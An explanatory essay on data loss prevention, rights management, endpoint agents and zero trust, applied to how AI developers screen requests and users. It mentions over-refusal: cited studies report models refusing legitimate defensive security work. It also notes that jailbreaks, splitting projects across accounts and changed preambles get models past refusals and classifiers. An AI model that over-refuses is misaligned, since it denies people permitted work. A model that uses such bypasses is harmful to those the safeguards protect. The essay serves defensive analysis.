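# From content inspection to access control: rights management, zero trust and AI access tiers

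## Two ways to stop misuse: reading the content and checking the user

Content inspection and access control are two ways to prevent misuse of a computer system. Content inspection allows or blocks something based on what it contains. For example, a mail server scans an outgoing message and holds it back if it finds a list of credit card numbers. Access control allows or blocks a request based on who makes it, which resource they want and the conditions of the request. For example, a file server opens the payroll folder only for the payroll department.

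Companies use both methods to keep confidential data from leaking, and AI developers use them to keep people from getting harmful help from their models. Dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate work or harm, are particularly hard for AI developers to handle. Suppose a security engineer and a criminal send an AI model the same message, with the source code of an online shop's payment server and a request to find a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider break in) and write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). The engineer works for the shop and wants proof that the flaw is real before asking colleagues to drop other work and fix it. The criminal has a stolen copy of the code and wants the customers' card numbers.

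### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data and logs, warns about or blocks its movement out of an organisation. Much of what it is meant to catch is accidental. *Beyond data loss prevention* (Burlend, 2017), a white paper from the security firm NCC Group, lists ten fines that the UK's data protection regulator issued for email errors and abuse between 2011 and 2016. The fines totalled £960,250, and most were for sending personal data to the wrong people.

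Securosis' *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution*, an early buyer's guide, compares content to a letter and context, such as sender, recipient, size and time, to its envelope. The guide describes one product that relied only on context. It tracked files by the server they came from and could block a file from a sensitive server from being emailed out, but it missed untracked copies of the same file and didn't cover machines without the software. The remedy was to inspect the content, since a scanner that recognises the data can protect it wherever it appears.

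To read content, the software first has to unpack it, which may mean extracting a spreadsheet from a Word document inside a zip archive. It then applies one or more of three basic techniques.

The simplest way to inspect content is to match patterns. For example, a rule can search for sixteen digits in a row that pass the card industry's checksum, which doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the resulting digits, and requires the total to be divisible by ten. One in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes by chance, so products also look for supporting evidence, such as a nearby name and address. Patterns work well for card numbers and health codes but are little use for a business plan, which has no fixed form.

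Fingerprinting detects text from documents that the company has already chosen to protect. The software computes a hash, a short value derived from the text, and compares it with the hashes of outgoing text. A hash of the whole file stops matching as soon as someone edits a word. Better products therefore hash short, overlapping stretches of text, starting each one a set number of characters after the last, until they cover the document. A single paragraph pasted into a chat message will then produce a match.

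Statistical classifiers work like spam filters. They learn from a large collection of sensitive documents and flag anything similar, including documents that nobody registered in advance. Securosis warns that they produce both false alarms and misses, and an administrator can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Partial fingerprint matching has the same trade-off. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes a tool that lets the administrator choose how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. A high setting gives few false alarms but more misses.

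DLP can run at the network gateway, where it inspects outgoing traffic; alongside file stores, where it scans stored files; or on the user's machine, where it can stop someone copying a file to a USB stick. Microsoft sells a product that covers all three, as well as the text that employees send to chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. When a rule matches, the product can warn the user, block the action, block it unless the user types a justification, or quarantine the file.

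All of this works only if the software can read the data, and it can't read encrypted data. Companies can get around this for web traffic, as Burlend describes. The gateway intercepts the employee's request and opens one encrypted connection to the website and another to the employee. It then decrypts what the employee sends, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it on. No similar method works for a file that an employee has encrypted with a private password, so the company can only block or flag all encrypted files, including harmless ones.

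Cruder disguises also work. Securosis noted that even ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, could defeat partial document matching. Microsoft lists password-protected files, image-only files and documents that lack the original form's text among the things its fingerprints miss, so a photograph of a page or a thorough rewrite gets past. A classifier is more likely to catch a paraphrase, but as usual it also raises more false alarms. Content inspection therefore protects much better against carelessness than against intent, because an employee who picks the wrong recipient hasn't disguised the attachment, as a thief would.

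### Access control

Access control avoids the problem of reading content by checking the user instead. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the process of granting or denying specific requests to use information or to enter a building. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson describes a guard standing between a request and the thing requested. The guard needs to know who is asking and what that person may do, so it works the same way whether a file is in plain English or encrypted.

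The arrangement involves three separate jobs. Authentication establishes who the requester is, typically with a password or a security key, as when the shop's engineer signs in. Authorisation determines what the requester may do. For example, a list may let the engineer open the payment server's code but not the customer database. Accountability means being able to establish afterwards who did what, and it relies on a log of the guard's decisions, such as a record that she opened the code at 9.14 on Tuesday.

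The "who" in all three is called the principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal can be a person, a group, a machine or a program. When a company's employees share an account, a log that names the account does not show which employee was using it.

Least privilege is the rule that each user and each program should have only the access the task needs, so that a mistake or a stolen password does limited damage. Over time, users and programs tend to accumulate more access than they need. Lampson explains that people with too little access cannot do their work and complain at once, while too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack.

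Checking the user also doesn't control what that person does after getting access. An engineer who is allowed to open a file can copy it and send it on unless something else prevents it. Rights management is meant to close this gap by encrypting the document so that limits on its use still apply wherever it is sent. Zero trust is meant to narrow the gap by checking every request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

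### The AI counterparts

AI developers have built their own versions of both methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's defences against misuse, which include training the model not to fulfil harmful requests, monitoring its use with classifiers, and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users.

Refusal training happens before release. Developers show the model examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, then reward it for responses that human raters prefer. This training makes the model less likely to comply with harmful requests but leaves it capable of doing so, and users have found many adversarial prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get it to comply.

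Input and output classifiers are separate models that run alongside the main one. An input classifier scores the user's message for harm, and an output classifier reads the AI system's answer and blocks it if it appears harmful. The output classifier has roughly the same role as a DLP scanner at the gateway, and similar weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that users can get past such filters by splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts, and that the filters may block a good deal of legitimate science.

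Every request to a hosted model also arrives through an account, so developers can control access by checking who holds it. The account may be anonymous, or the developer may have verified the user's identity and purpose, a practice that banks call know-your-customer checks. In July 2025, user verification was much less developed than content inspection. The Frontier Model Forum found refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in the published safety frameworks of all its member firms, but still classed user verification as experimental or proposed.

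The analogy with a file server is imperfect because a file exists before anyone asks for it, so the server can grant access to that file and no other. A model composes each answer on demand, so the developer has to authorise a capability. For example, it is hard to let users have exploits written for their own payment server without also letting them have exploits written for other people's. Developers can therefore apply least privilege only coarsely, unless a person or program reads the requests.

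### One request, two senders

A classifier that receives the same input from the engineer and the criminal has to give both the same decision, even if it analyzes the payment server's code perfectly, predicts exactly what the exploit would do, and detects every jailbreak and cipher. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes this limit for security tools generally: a filter that evaluates only the payload cannot base its decision on the requester's role.

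Letting people state their role in the message does not help, since a criminal can type "I am authorised to test this system" as easily as an engineer can. Models may also learn to treat such statements as a warning sign. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams made to AI models while defending live systems in a US collegiate competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rephrased refused requests to leave out the authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that fall may be random variation between runs. The three models date from 2024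 and the study covered a single competition, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The dilemma remains, however, because a model that accepted claims of authorisation would be easy to fool, while one that distrusts them penalises honest users.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that models ignore a request's stated purpose. They found that three leading models refused a request to collect credential files from cloud storage and erase the logs, but carried out the same request when it came with a different preamble. Their framework rates the technical substance on five scales: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. A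 request much like the payment server one, to scan private code and write exploits for any vulnerabilities found, counts as a "meaningful contribution" to an attack, one step below near-full automation. This approach would make decisions consistent, which is useful, but the engineer and the criminal would still get the same decision on the same request.

Whether a developer should answer a given request from everyone depends on the share of senders who are malicious (*p*), the benefit of helping a legitimate sender (*B*) and the harm of helping a malicious one (*H*). Answering everyone does more good than harm when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the developer should answer as long as fewer than one sender in a hundred is malicious. A policy that treats all senders alike will either help every malicious sender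 or refuse every legitimate one.

An identity check helps by sorting senders into groups with different values of *p*. Suppose that one in twenty anonymous senders is malicious, compared with one in ten thousand verified security professionals. With the same harm and benefit, the developer should refuse the first group and answer the second. But if the harm is a million times the benefit, the developer should refuse even the verified group. Verification is therefore most useful for moderately dangerous requests, and less useful for those where a single bad answer could be catastrophic.

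How often attackers and defenders send the same requests is an empirical question, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* avoids claiming that they generally do. Reading the content is enough to identify many malicious requests. Linder and colleagues cite an instruction to encrypt a Windows system folder on a remote machine, something legitimate users almost never need to do. When a request is ambiguous, the two methods can be combined. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests classifiers that detect dual-use cyber requests and allow them only for authorised users.

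The identity check has blind spots too. It can establish that the engineer is who she says she is, works for the shop and has no criminal record, but not what she will do with the exploit next month if she is dismissed or bribed. Lampson remarks that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way to break into a system. The Frontier Model Forum observes that vetting staff at high-containment laboratories "may not reliably predict future malicious intent", and that impostors can pass user verification with stolen identities.

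A verified account does make the user accountable. If the shop's card numbers appear for sale, the request has a name attached to it, and knowing this may deter some people from asking. Lampson thinks everyday security depends more on this kind of deterrence than on locks. In his view, burglars stay away from most houses because the police catch enough of them. He makes an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no court can reach the attacker. Some of the misuse that most worries AI developers, such as help with a biological weapon, looks more like this exception, because punishment afterwards would repair very little of the harm.

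Each method can catch some misuse that the other misses, and developers have so far put most of their effort into reading the content. Should they rely more on controlling who has access and less on filtering each output?

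## Rights management and endpoint agents: controlling documents after they leave the server

A file server can control access to a file only while the file stays on the server. Suppose the online shop's engineer emails a report on the flaw in the payment server to a contractor who will help fix it. DLP software should let the email through, since the contractor needs the report. But the contractor then has a copy outside the shop's control, and can forward it, print it or leave it open on a laptop in a café.

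Rights management and endpoint agents are the two main ways companies keep some control over copies of documents that have left the server. Rights management encrypts chosen documents, which protects them on any machine. An endpoint agent is security software that observes or restricts what happens on a user's machine. It covers many documents, but only on machines where it is running.

### How rights management works

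Rights management comes from the entertainment business. In the 1990s companies such as Microsoft and RealNetworks encrypted music and video to stop customers copying them. Microsoft adapted its system for office documents in 2003 and added a cloud version in 2013, according to *How to Break Microsoft Rights Management Services* (Grothe, Mainka and colleagues, 2016).

Microsoft's *How the Azure Rights Management service works* explains the cloud version in detail. Each customer company has a pair of long-lived keys. Staff can encrypt data with the public key, but only Microsoft's service can decrypt it, using the private key. The engineer's report would go through these steps:

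1. The engineer's copy of Word generates a random key, called the content key, and encrypts the report with it.
2. Word creates a policy that lists who may do what. In this case the payments team may edit and print the report, and the contractor may only read it.
3. Word encrypts the policy and the content key with the company's public key, signs the policy in the engineer's name and attaches the result to the file.
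4. When the contractor opens the file, the contractor's copy of Word signs the contractor in to Microsoft's service and sends it the policy. The report itself stays where it is.
5. The service decrypts the policy and looks up the contractor's rights. If there are any, it encrypts the content key again, this time with the contractor's own public key, and sends it back with a list of the rights. This package is the use licence.
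6. The contractor's machine decrypts the licence and then the report. Word displays the text and disables whatever the licence does not allow, such as printing and copying.

The engineer can email the report, carry it on a USB stick or store it with any cloud provider, because a stranger who finds it cannot get a licence to open it. But encryption only controls who can open the report. Once it is open, the ban on printing depends on Word enforcing it.

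Some applications do not support usage limits. Microsoft's system can still encrypt their files, but it decrypts each file before the application opens it, and the policy grants every right, so anyone who can read the file can also edit it, copy it and pass it on.

### Expiry, revocation and offline use

A use licence normally lasts 30 days, during which the contractor can reopen the report without signing in again, even offline. *Changing the Offline Access Period for Sensitivity Labels* (2025), from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a handbook and blog for administrators, points out that the licence works only on the device that received it. A former employee who has returned the laptop therefore cannot use the licence.

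The drawback is that revoking access takes effect late. If the contractor opens the report on 1 June and the engineer revokes access on 5 June, the contractor can still read it until 1 July. An administrator can shorten this offline period, or require a new check every time the document is opened, which rules out reading it offline. Microsoft's *Restrict access to content by using sensitivity labels to apply encryption* recommends seven days for contracts and security reports, which would move the contractor's cut-off to 8 June. For source code, passwords and customer records, it recommends no offline access.

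An expiry date the author sets in advance is more reliable than revocation. The licence contains the date, so the contractor's machine can apply it without contacting the server. However, Microsoft warns that some email programs still display expired messages they have already stored. The person who protected the document keeps full control of it after it expires, and can still open it after revoking access.

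Revocation has further gaps. According to Microsoft's *Track and revoke access to your files*, authors can revoke access only to local copies of Office files, not to files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The system recognises a file by an identifier that changes when someone uploads the file to SharePoint and downloads it again. The downloaded copy stays readable after the author revokes the original, and the author's log of who has tried to open the file leaves out attempts to open that copy.

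Despite these gaps, the engineer is better off than with an ordinary attachment, which nobody can recall. The engineer is also better off than an AI developer whose model has already delivered an answer as plain text.

### Locks or guards

In *Data Loss Prevention with Enterprise Rights Management* (2008), Miller argued that companies were buying the wrong kind of protection. Customers kept asking Miller, a former Microsoft program manager, about blocking USB ports to stop leaks. Miller compared this to leaving a building without locks and hiring a guard, who cannot cover every door. Miller saw the same fault in scanning network traffic. All such tools are reactive, because they try to catch data on its way out, when it is usually too late.

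Miller's example was Microsoft itself. Before the company had rights management, any interesting email, even one clearly marked confidential, reached the press by the end of the working day. Company policy, traffic inspection and the threat of dismissal had not stopped the leaks.

The argument about exits is sound. A scanner has to recognise the data at every exit, and one unwatched exit is enough for a leak, whereas an encrypted file stays unreadable to outsiders whichever way it leaves. The email example is weaker than it looks, because Miller does not report whether the leaks stopped once Microsoft used its own product, and the people forwarding those emails were authorised readers, whom rights management restrains least.

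Miller admitted that an authorised reader can photograph the screen, retype the text or use unusual screen-capture software, and that rights management can do little about it. Security engineers call this the "analog hole", because the information escapes through the visible page instead of the digital file. Miller still considered the protection strong enough for most situations.

How much the analog hole matters depends on how much the reader wants to take. Grothe and colleagues left screenshots and photographs out of their security analysis because these do not scale well, and they wrote that view-only access prevents large-scale leaks in practice. Photographing a customer database page by page is tedious, although phones that convert pictures to text have made it easier. But a reader can photograph a password or the price in a takeover bid in one shot, or memorize it.

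### Why adoption was limited

Rights management spread slowly. In an early blog post, Securosis wrote that even Microsoft and Adobe, the largest sellers, struggled to get beyond workgroup-sized deployments. They might sell more licences, but few people used the product day to day.

One obstacle was that every application that opens a protected document has to support the system. In 2008, as Miller noted, Office for the Mac did not. The problem has since shrunk, but Åsne Holtklimpen, who writes about Microsoft's data protection tools, acknowledges in *You labelled your data. Now prove it means something* (Agder in the cloud, 2026) that Microsoft's own applications still differ in the protection they support.

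Sharing with outsiders was another obstacle, because the service can issue a licence only to someone whose identity it can check. The original product ran on a company's own servers and relied on its staff directory. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure Rights Management?*, the cloud version needs no special arrangement between organisations before they share protected files, and it automatically supports partners who already have a Microsoft directory. If a company opens an item to anyone who can sign in, recipients without such a directory can use a Google account or a one-time passcode for emails and meeting invitations, but not for separate documents.

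Securosis thought the biggest obstacle was the author, who has to remember to turn protection on, understand the available rights and decide which colleagues should have each of them. The engineer might take this trouble over a report on a serious flaw, but few people will do it for every spreadsheet. If the author forgets, the document has no protection.

Securosis proposed content analysis as the remedy. Software would read each document and apply rights according to a central policy, with one set for a document containing a card number and another for an engineering plan. Securosis expected the software to make mistakes and thought users would often have to confirm its choices, but saw no other way to make rights management practical for a whole company.

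This made access control depend on content inspection, the method Miller had hoped to replace. If the classifier misses a sensitive document, it goes unencrypted, and a false alarm may lock colleagues out of a harmless one. But inspection is more likely to work here than at the network gateway, because the classifier can scan a document soon after somebody writes it, before a thief has disguised it.

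Microsoft has since built a system like this. An administrator defines sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", and can attach encryption and usage rights to each. Authors choose a label by hand, or a policy applies one automatically. Practical 365's *Constant and Evolving Change to Improve Sensitivity Label Functionality* explains that anyone with an Office 365 licence can read labelled documents, but automatic labelling requires a higher subscription than manual labelling. Even giving all the files in a SharePoint library the same default label counts as automatic labelling. *Legacy Microsoft Office Files Processed by Auto-Labelling* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft has extended automatic labelling to the old .doc, .xls and .ppt formats, which Office stopped using as its defaults in 2007.

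There is little independent evidence on adoption. Microsoft does not publish how many customers use sensitivity labels or what share of stored files the labels protect. In 2025 Microsoft 365 for IT Pros could only guess that use had grown steadily. Even a count of labels would overstate the use of rights management, because many companies start with labels that apply no encryption. Holtklimpen says that organisations spend far more time configuring protection than proving that it works, for example by checking what happens when an outside partner tries to open a confidential file.

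### Endpoint agents

An endpoint agent runs on the employee's machine and applies the company's rules to whatever it finds there, so authors do not have to protect each document and outsiders do not need accounts. *Microsoft Makes Endpoint Data Loss Prevention Generally Available* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2020) describes how Microsoft built the necessary code into Windows 10 and its Edge browser, so that companies using them did not have to install a separate agent.

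An endpoint agent's main advantage over a gateway scanner is that it can read data, such as a customer list, before an employee locks it in a password-protected archive. The agent can also control actions that send nothing across the company's network. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists actions an agent can control, including copying to a USB stick, printing, copying to the clipboard, uploading to a cloud service and sending by Bluetooth.

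If a Word file contains sensitive data, the endpoint agent can let the user copy and paste within that file but block pasting into another document. On Windows, the agent keeps applying existing rules while the machine is offline. When the machine reconnects, the agent reports what happened while it was offline.

Burlend describes a case where either control might have helped. A Europol employee copied a 700-page report on terrorist groups to a USB device and then to a home storage device that was open to the internet without a password. An endpoint agent could have blocked the copy to the USB device. Rights management would have let the employee copy the report, but strangers would not have been able to read the encrypted file.

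Endpoint agents cannot protect everything, even on the machines that run them. Until spring 2026, Microsoft's agent could protect only content that the user had saved to disk, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal*, a repost of a Microsoft notice. Microsoft then added protection for unsaved files but left it off by default. Microsoft's *Close the gaps* (2026) acknowledges that an endpoint agent is also not well suited to reading the encrypted traffic of a third-party Office add-in. Microsoft recommends adding controls in the browser and on the network to cover what the agent misses.

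Machines with no agent are a larger gap. The company has to enrol each device, and it may have no right to enrol a contractor's laptop. Employees who use their own phones and computers for work may also object. Burlend notes that the company could end up viewing personal content unrelated to work.

Coverage also varies by operating system. *Data Leakage Prevention* (Hauer, 2014) compared five leading commercial products. Symantec's endpoint agents ran only on Windows, and neither RSA's nor McAfee's product properly supported Linux. Verdasys covered Windows, Linux and Mac, and used this as a selling point. The differences have since narrowed, but Microsoft's documentation still lists controls that work on Windows and not on Macs, including those on pasting text into a browser and copying files to a remote desktop session.

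Users may also be able to disable or bypass an agent. Hauer cites McAfee's own list of known issues, which showed that part of its agent did not load when Windows started in safe mode, a reduced mode meant for repairs. The web traffic rules and some email rules then stopped working. Hauer complains that vendors design for the "dumbest assumable user" when they should assume the cleverest, since a company's own administrators can leak data and know exactly which controls are in place.

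Agents work by monitoring employees. When someone copies a file to a USB stick, Microsoft's agent can record the user, the file's name and location, the time, the application and the stick's serial number. One setting logs activity on all Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, even on devices to which no policy applies. The Verdasys product could even record keystrokes and screen contents. Hauer notes that the law may require employers to inform staff about permanent surveillance and get their consent. An intrusive agent may also make staff feel distrusted and less willing to follow the rules, although it depends partly on their cooperation.

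### When encryption blocks inspection

Rights management and DLP can conflict, because a company that encrypts its most sensitive documents may prevent DLP from inspecting them. *Your encrypted emails seem to be bypassing DLP Cloud Service for Email*, a support article from Broadcom, which now sells Symantec's DLP software, describes an example. Emails protected by Microsoft's rights management passed through Broadcom's service uninspected until an administrator registered the credentials the service needed to read them.

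Microsoft's system has super users, which are people or services that can decrypt anything encrypted for the organisation. Making the scanner a super user lets it inspect encrypted documents again, but somewhat weakens least privilege. An attacker who takes over a super user's account can read every protected document in the company, rather than just one employee's files.

Microsoft's own endpoint agent had a similar gap until 2026. It did not classify Office documents protected by rights management, so for more than five years after the agent's release, companies that used both products could not rely on it to inspect the contents of those documents. Microsoft (2025) added the capability to its public roadmap in August 2025. Microsoft (2026) told customers in March 2026 that the agent would start classifying the protected documents, and the roadmap listed the change as launched by 1 June.

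The agent now classifies a protected file when someone uses it in an application. It can also do so if the administrator has turned on just-in-time protection, which keeps a file on the machine until the agent has checked it. Encryption and key handling have not changed. The endpoint is a natural place to inspect a protected file because an authorised user who has it open already has a readable copy there. The announcement covers only Office documents on enrolled Windows devices, which excludes the contractor's own laptop.

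Access control and content inspection now depend on each other. A company that labels files automatically must inspect their contents to decide which ones to encrypt, and its inspection software then needs permission to decrypt them.

### Trusting software on someone else's machine

On a file server, the guard in Lampson's model of access control runs on the company's own machine. Rights management and endpoint agents move part of the guard's work to the user's machine, so they rely on trusted software there. For example, Word has to enforce the ban on printing, and the endpoint agent has to keep working.

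Early on, Microsoft's rights management software verified Word's digital signature before requesting a licence, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2005). This was meant to ensure that the program would enforce the author's limits and was not a tool for breaking them.

Grothe and colleagues showed in 2016 that a user with view-only permission for a Word document in Office 2013 or Office 365 could completely remove Microsoft's rights management protection, without administrator rights on the computer. They concluded that the system could enforce only all-or-nothing access. Microsoft acknowledged the finding, but replied that limits on printing or modifying content that a user may legitimately open "are not guaranteed by cryptography or other hard technical means".

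The test is ten years old, and Microsoft may have made that attack harder since. The researchers argued that the attack could never be made impossible, because anyone allowed to view a document must receive the decrypted text. Stricter checks on the requesting application, or trusted hardware in the user's machine, would make it harder, but the researchers left open whether either would be enough.

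Someone with no right to view a document could not bypass the encryption, even with full control of their own computer. The researchers also found that a view-only user could alter a document so that it still appeared to come from its author. Cryptography could fix this too, because a digital signature on the content would expose the change. A signature works because it only has to reveal tampering, whereas a ban on copying has to keep text from someone who is already reading it.

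A company should assume that anyone who can read a document can copy it, given enough skill and motive. Restrictions on use still help prevent careless leaks. Disabling printing, for example, will stop most people who would otherwise have left a confidential page on the printer. Companies can also require a managed device that passes security checks, as zero trust does, though this excludes some people with a legitimate need for the document.

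How many leaks these controls prevent is largely unknown. Grothe and colleagues tested whether a determined user could break one product, but did not measure how often users do so. Hauer's comparison relies mainly on the vendors' own descriptions and reports no tests. In *Data and Information Leakage Prevention Within the Scope of Information Security*, Hauer (2015) then analysed breaches reported in 2014 and again concluded that DLP products do not reliably protect information. But breach reports leave out the leaks that a product stopped, so they cannot show how much the products helped.

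For its most sensitive documents, a company can avoid trusting the reader's machine by never sending the file to it. Grothe and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for a server that keeps the document, carries out any edits itself and sends the reader only a picture of the page. For settings such as payment card systems, Burlend similarly suggests terminals that store no data, have no ports and connect to a secured server. Keeping files on a server is inconvenient for anyone who works offline or needs to move files around, and it doesn't stop the reader from photographing the screen.

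## Zero trust: judging every request by identity, device and context

A company that keeps its documents on a server still has to decide who may connect to that server. For years most companies decided mainly by location. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and a machine on the inside could reach much of what the company owned. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare this design to a medieval castle with a moat and a single guarded gate, where nobody checks people again once they are inside.

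At the online shop, the payment server would accept connections from any computer in the office, including a receptionist's computer that a criminal has infected through an email attachment. The criminal can then move from that computer to the payment server, which security engineers call lateral movement. When the shop's engineer works from home, she is outside the firewall and needs a virtual private network (VPN) to reach the server. The VPN is an encrypted connection that gives her laptop the same access as a computer in the office.

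Zero trust is a security design in which coming from inside the network does not make a request trusted. Before granting any request, the system checks the user's identity, the state of the device and the context, such as the time and the user's recent activity. It would refuse a request from an infected computer at reception but accept one from an engineer's laptop, whether the engineer is at the office or at home.

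### Where the idea came from

The idea of zero trust predates the name. From 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of mostly large companies, argued that the firewall at the edge of the network was losing its value, a trend it called "de-perimeterisation". Its members bought security products and were tired of what vendors offered. Early slides by Simmonds, the security director of the chemical company ICI, in *Architectures for a Jericho Environment*, list Boeing, HSBC and the BBC among the members. Simmonds wanted protection as close as possible to what it protects, with the data itself encrypted.

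In May 2007 the Jericho Forum issued a version of its eleven "commandments". The fifth requires every device to be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. The sixth allows the level of trust to vary with location, the user's role and the risk of the transaction. The ninth is the most ambitious, because it makes access to data depend on security attributes of the data itself. Those attributes could be stored in the file, as in rights management, or in a separate system, and the access rights could change over time. The same few people could then open the engineer's report on the payment server from any network.

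The commandments conclude that de-perimeterisation "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". Rothman (2010) disagreed in *FireStarter*, a post on the Securosis blog. Rothman thought that the perimeter had changed much less than the forum had predicted, that most of the commandments were obvious, and that the argument held almost only for public cloud services. One forum member replied in the comments that the group had never proposed removing firewalls, and the first commandment does leave them a role in basic network protection. Much of the disagreement was about the word. A Securosis colleague of Rothman's agreed that the traditional perimeter was long dead but called "de-perimeterisation" a silly term, since the perimeters were shrinking and moving closer to the data.

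The forum closed in 2013. Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for its host, the standards body The Open Group, declared success and called de-perimeterisation an established "fact", citing cloud computing and employees' use of their own devices. Rothman was right that firewalls would survive. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) still expected most organisations to run perimeter defences alongside zero trust indefinitely. But companies now commonly keep their email and files in public cloud services, which Rothman treated as an exception.

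*15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), by ISC2, a professional body for security staff, traces the name "zero trust" to John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) attacked the old wish for a network like an M&M, hard on the outside and soft in the middle. The main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to US credit bureaus and had access to the clients' passwords. A crime ring offered Cummings $60 for each credit report. Cummings left in 2000 but had set up a laptop that let the ring keep downloading reports until 2002. The thieves stole about 30,000 identities, and direct losses came to at least $2.7 million. None of the bureaus noticed the scheme, which was discovered by one of their customers, Ford's credit company, after it checked its bills and heard complaints from victims.

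Kindervag proposed three rules, under which companies should secure every connection wherever it comes from, strictly enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic, inside the network as well as at its edge. Cancelling the passwords when Cummings left would probably have ended the theft, and that was ordinary good practice long before 2010. The third rule better addresses the two years of bulk downloads that raised no alarm at the bureaus. Kindervag also expected the logs to deter people. In 2008 officials caught US State Department employees looking at the passport files of presidential candidates, one of them out of "idle curiosity". Kindervag thought they might have left the files alone if they had known somebody was tracking them.

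### BeyondCorp and its tiers

Google began building BeyondCorp, its version of zero trust, after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the system. Google moved its internal applications onto the public internet behind an access proxy, a server that every request has to pass through. Laptops in Google's buildings join a network that closely resembles an outside one, so working in the office brings no extra access.

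Ward and Beyer follow one request from start to finish. A Google engineer, perhaps in a coffee shop, wants to open the code review application.

1. The laptop contacts the access proxy and presents a certificate, a cryptographic credential that identifies the device.
2. The proxy does not yet know who is using the laptop, so it redirects the engineer to a sign-in page. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity, and receives a short-lived token.
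3. A program called the access control engine checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the device and has it in good standing, and that both user and device have a high enough level of trust.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request to the application. A single failure is enough to block it.

The system repeats the third step on every request, so a laptop that loses its good standing at noon can lose access then, even though the engineer signed in properly that morning.

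*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains how Google sets a device's level of trust. Each device is assigned a maximum trust tier, and it qualifies for a resource when that tier is at least as high as the resource's minimum. The user must qualify separately, so a salesperson with a highly trusted laptop still can't open the engineers' tools. AI developers have since built access programmes on similar tiers, though these mostly sort users rather than devices.

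A program called the Trust Inferer sets the device's tier and recalculates it when the device's state changes or the device stops reporting. Osborn and colleagues give the example of a laptop that has been off the network for a while and has missed some updates. The table shows this example with tier numbers and resources invented for the online shop.

| State of the engineer's laptop | Device tier | Update service (minimum 1) | Staff calendar (minimum 2) | Payment server code (minimum 3) |
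|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully up to date | 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Missing noncritical patches | 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |
| Missing a critical patch, or infected | 1 | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Lost or stolen | 0 | Denied | Denied | Denied |

The engineer is the same trustworthy person in every row. Her access falls because an infected laptop would let a criminal act through her valid login, and a missing patch makes infection more likely. The update service needs a low minimum tier so that a laptop with problems can still download the fix and return to tier 3.

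High tiers inconvenience users because Google checks more often that they are present and may require them to install the latest system update within a few business days. Google therefore applies the principle of least privilege to devices, trying to give each one the lowest tier that its user's work requires.

One gateway in front of everything also lets Google change the rules quickly. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) reports that after attackers found a flaw in plugins that came with the Chrome browser, Google added a rule that sent anyone with an out-of-date Chrome to update instructions, and enforced it across the whole company within 30 minutes.

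The gateway can keep low-tier devices from submitting code, but it may not be able to determine whether a particular user should change a particular record. Google leaves such fine-grained decisions to the application behind the gateway.

### Bad records and exceptions

The reliability of a tier depends on the information used to assign it. By 2016 Google was combining records from more than 15 data sources, which together sent about three million updates a day. The sources often identified the same laptop in different ways. One might list an asset number and another the hard drive's serial number, and Google could not match the two records until a third contained both numbers.

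People also make data-entry mistakes, such as typing errors and swapped identifiers. When technicians move parts between machines during repairs, a single record may end up describing two laptops, and somebody may have to read the labels on both to sort it out. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they need.

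These errors at least produce complaints. An error that puts a device in too high a tier is harder to find because, as Lampson said of access in general, people who have too much don't report it. Google looks for conflicts between its sources instead of relying on any one of them, which should catch some of these errors. As a side benefit, the share of machines with the latest security patches rose as the inventory became more accurate, though Osborn and colleagues do not say by how much.

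Some devices and applications do not fit the rules. Installing and maintaining certificates on simple internet-connected gadgets may be impractical, so Google may put them in a tier of their own. Some older applications could not easily move behind the gateway and needed exceptions while their owners fixed them. Google gave each exception a named owner and an expiry date. The exceptions still made the system more complex, and employees found it harder to work out why they had been refused access. Google had to build another service to trace each decision and suggest a remedy.

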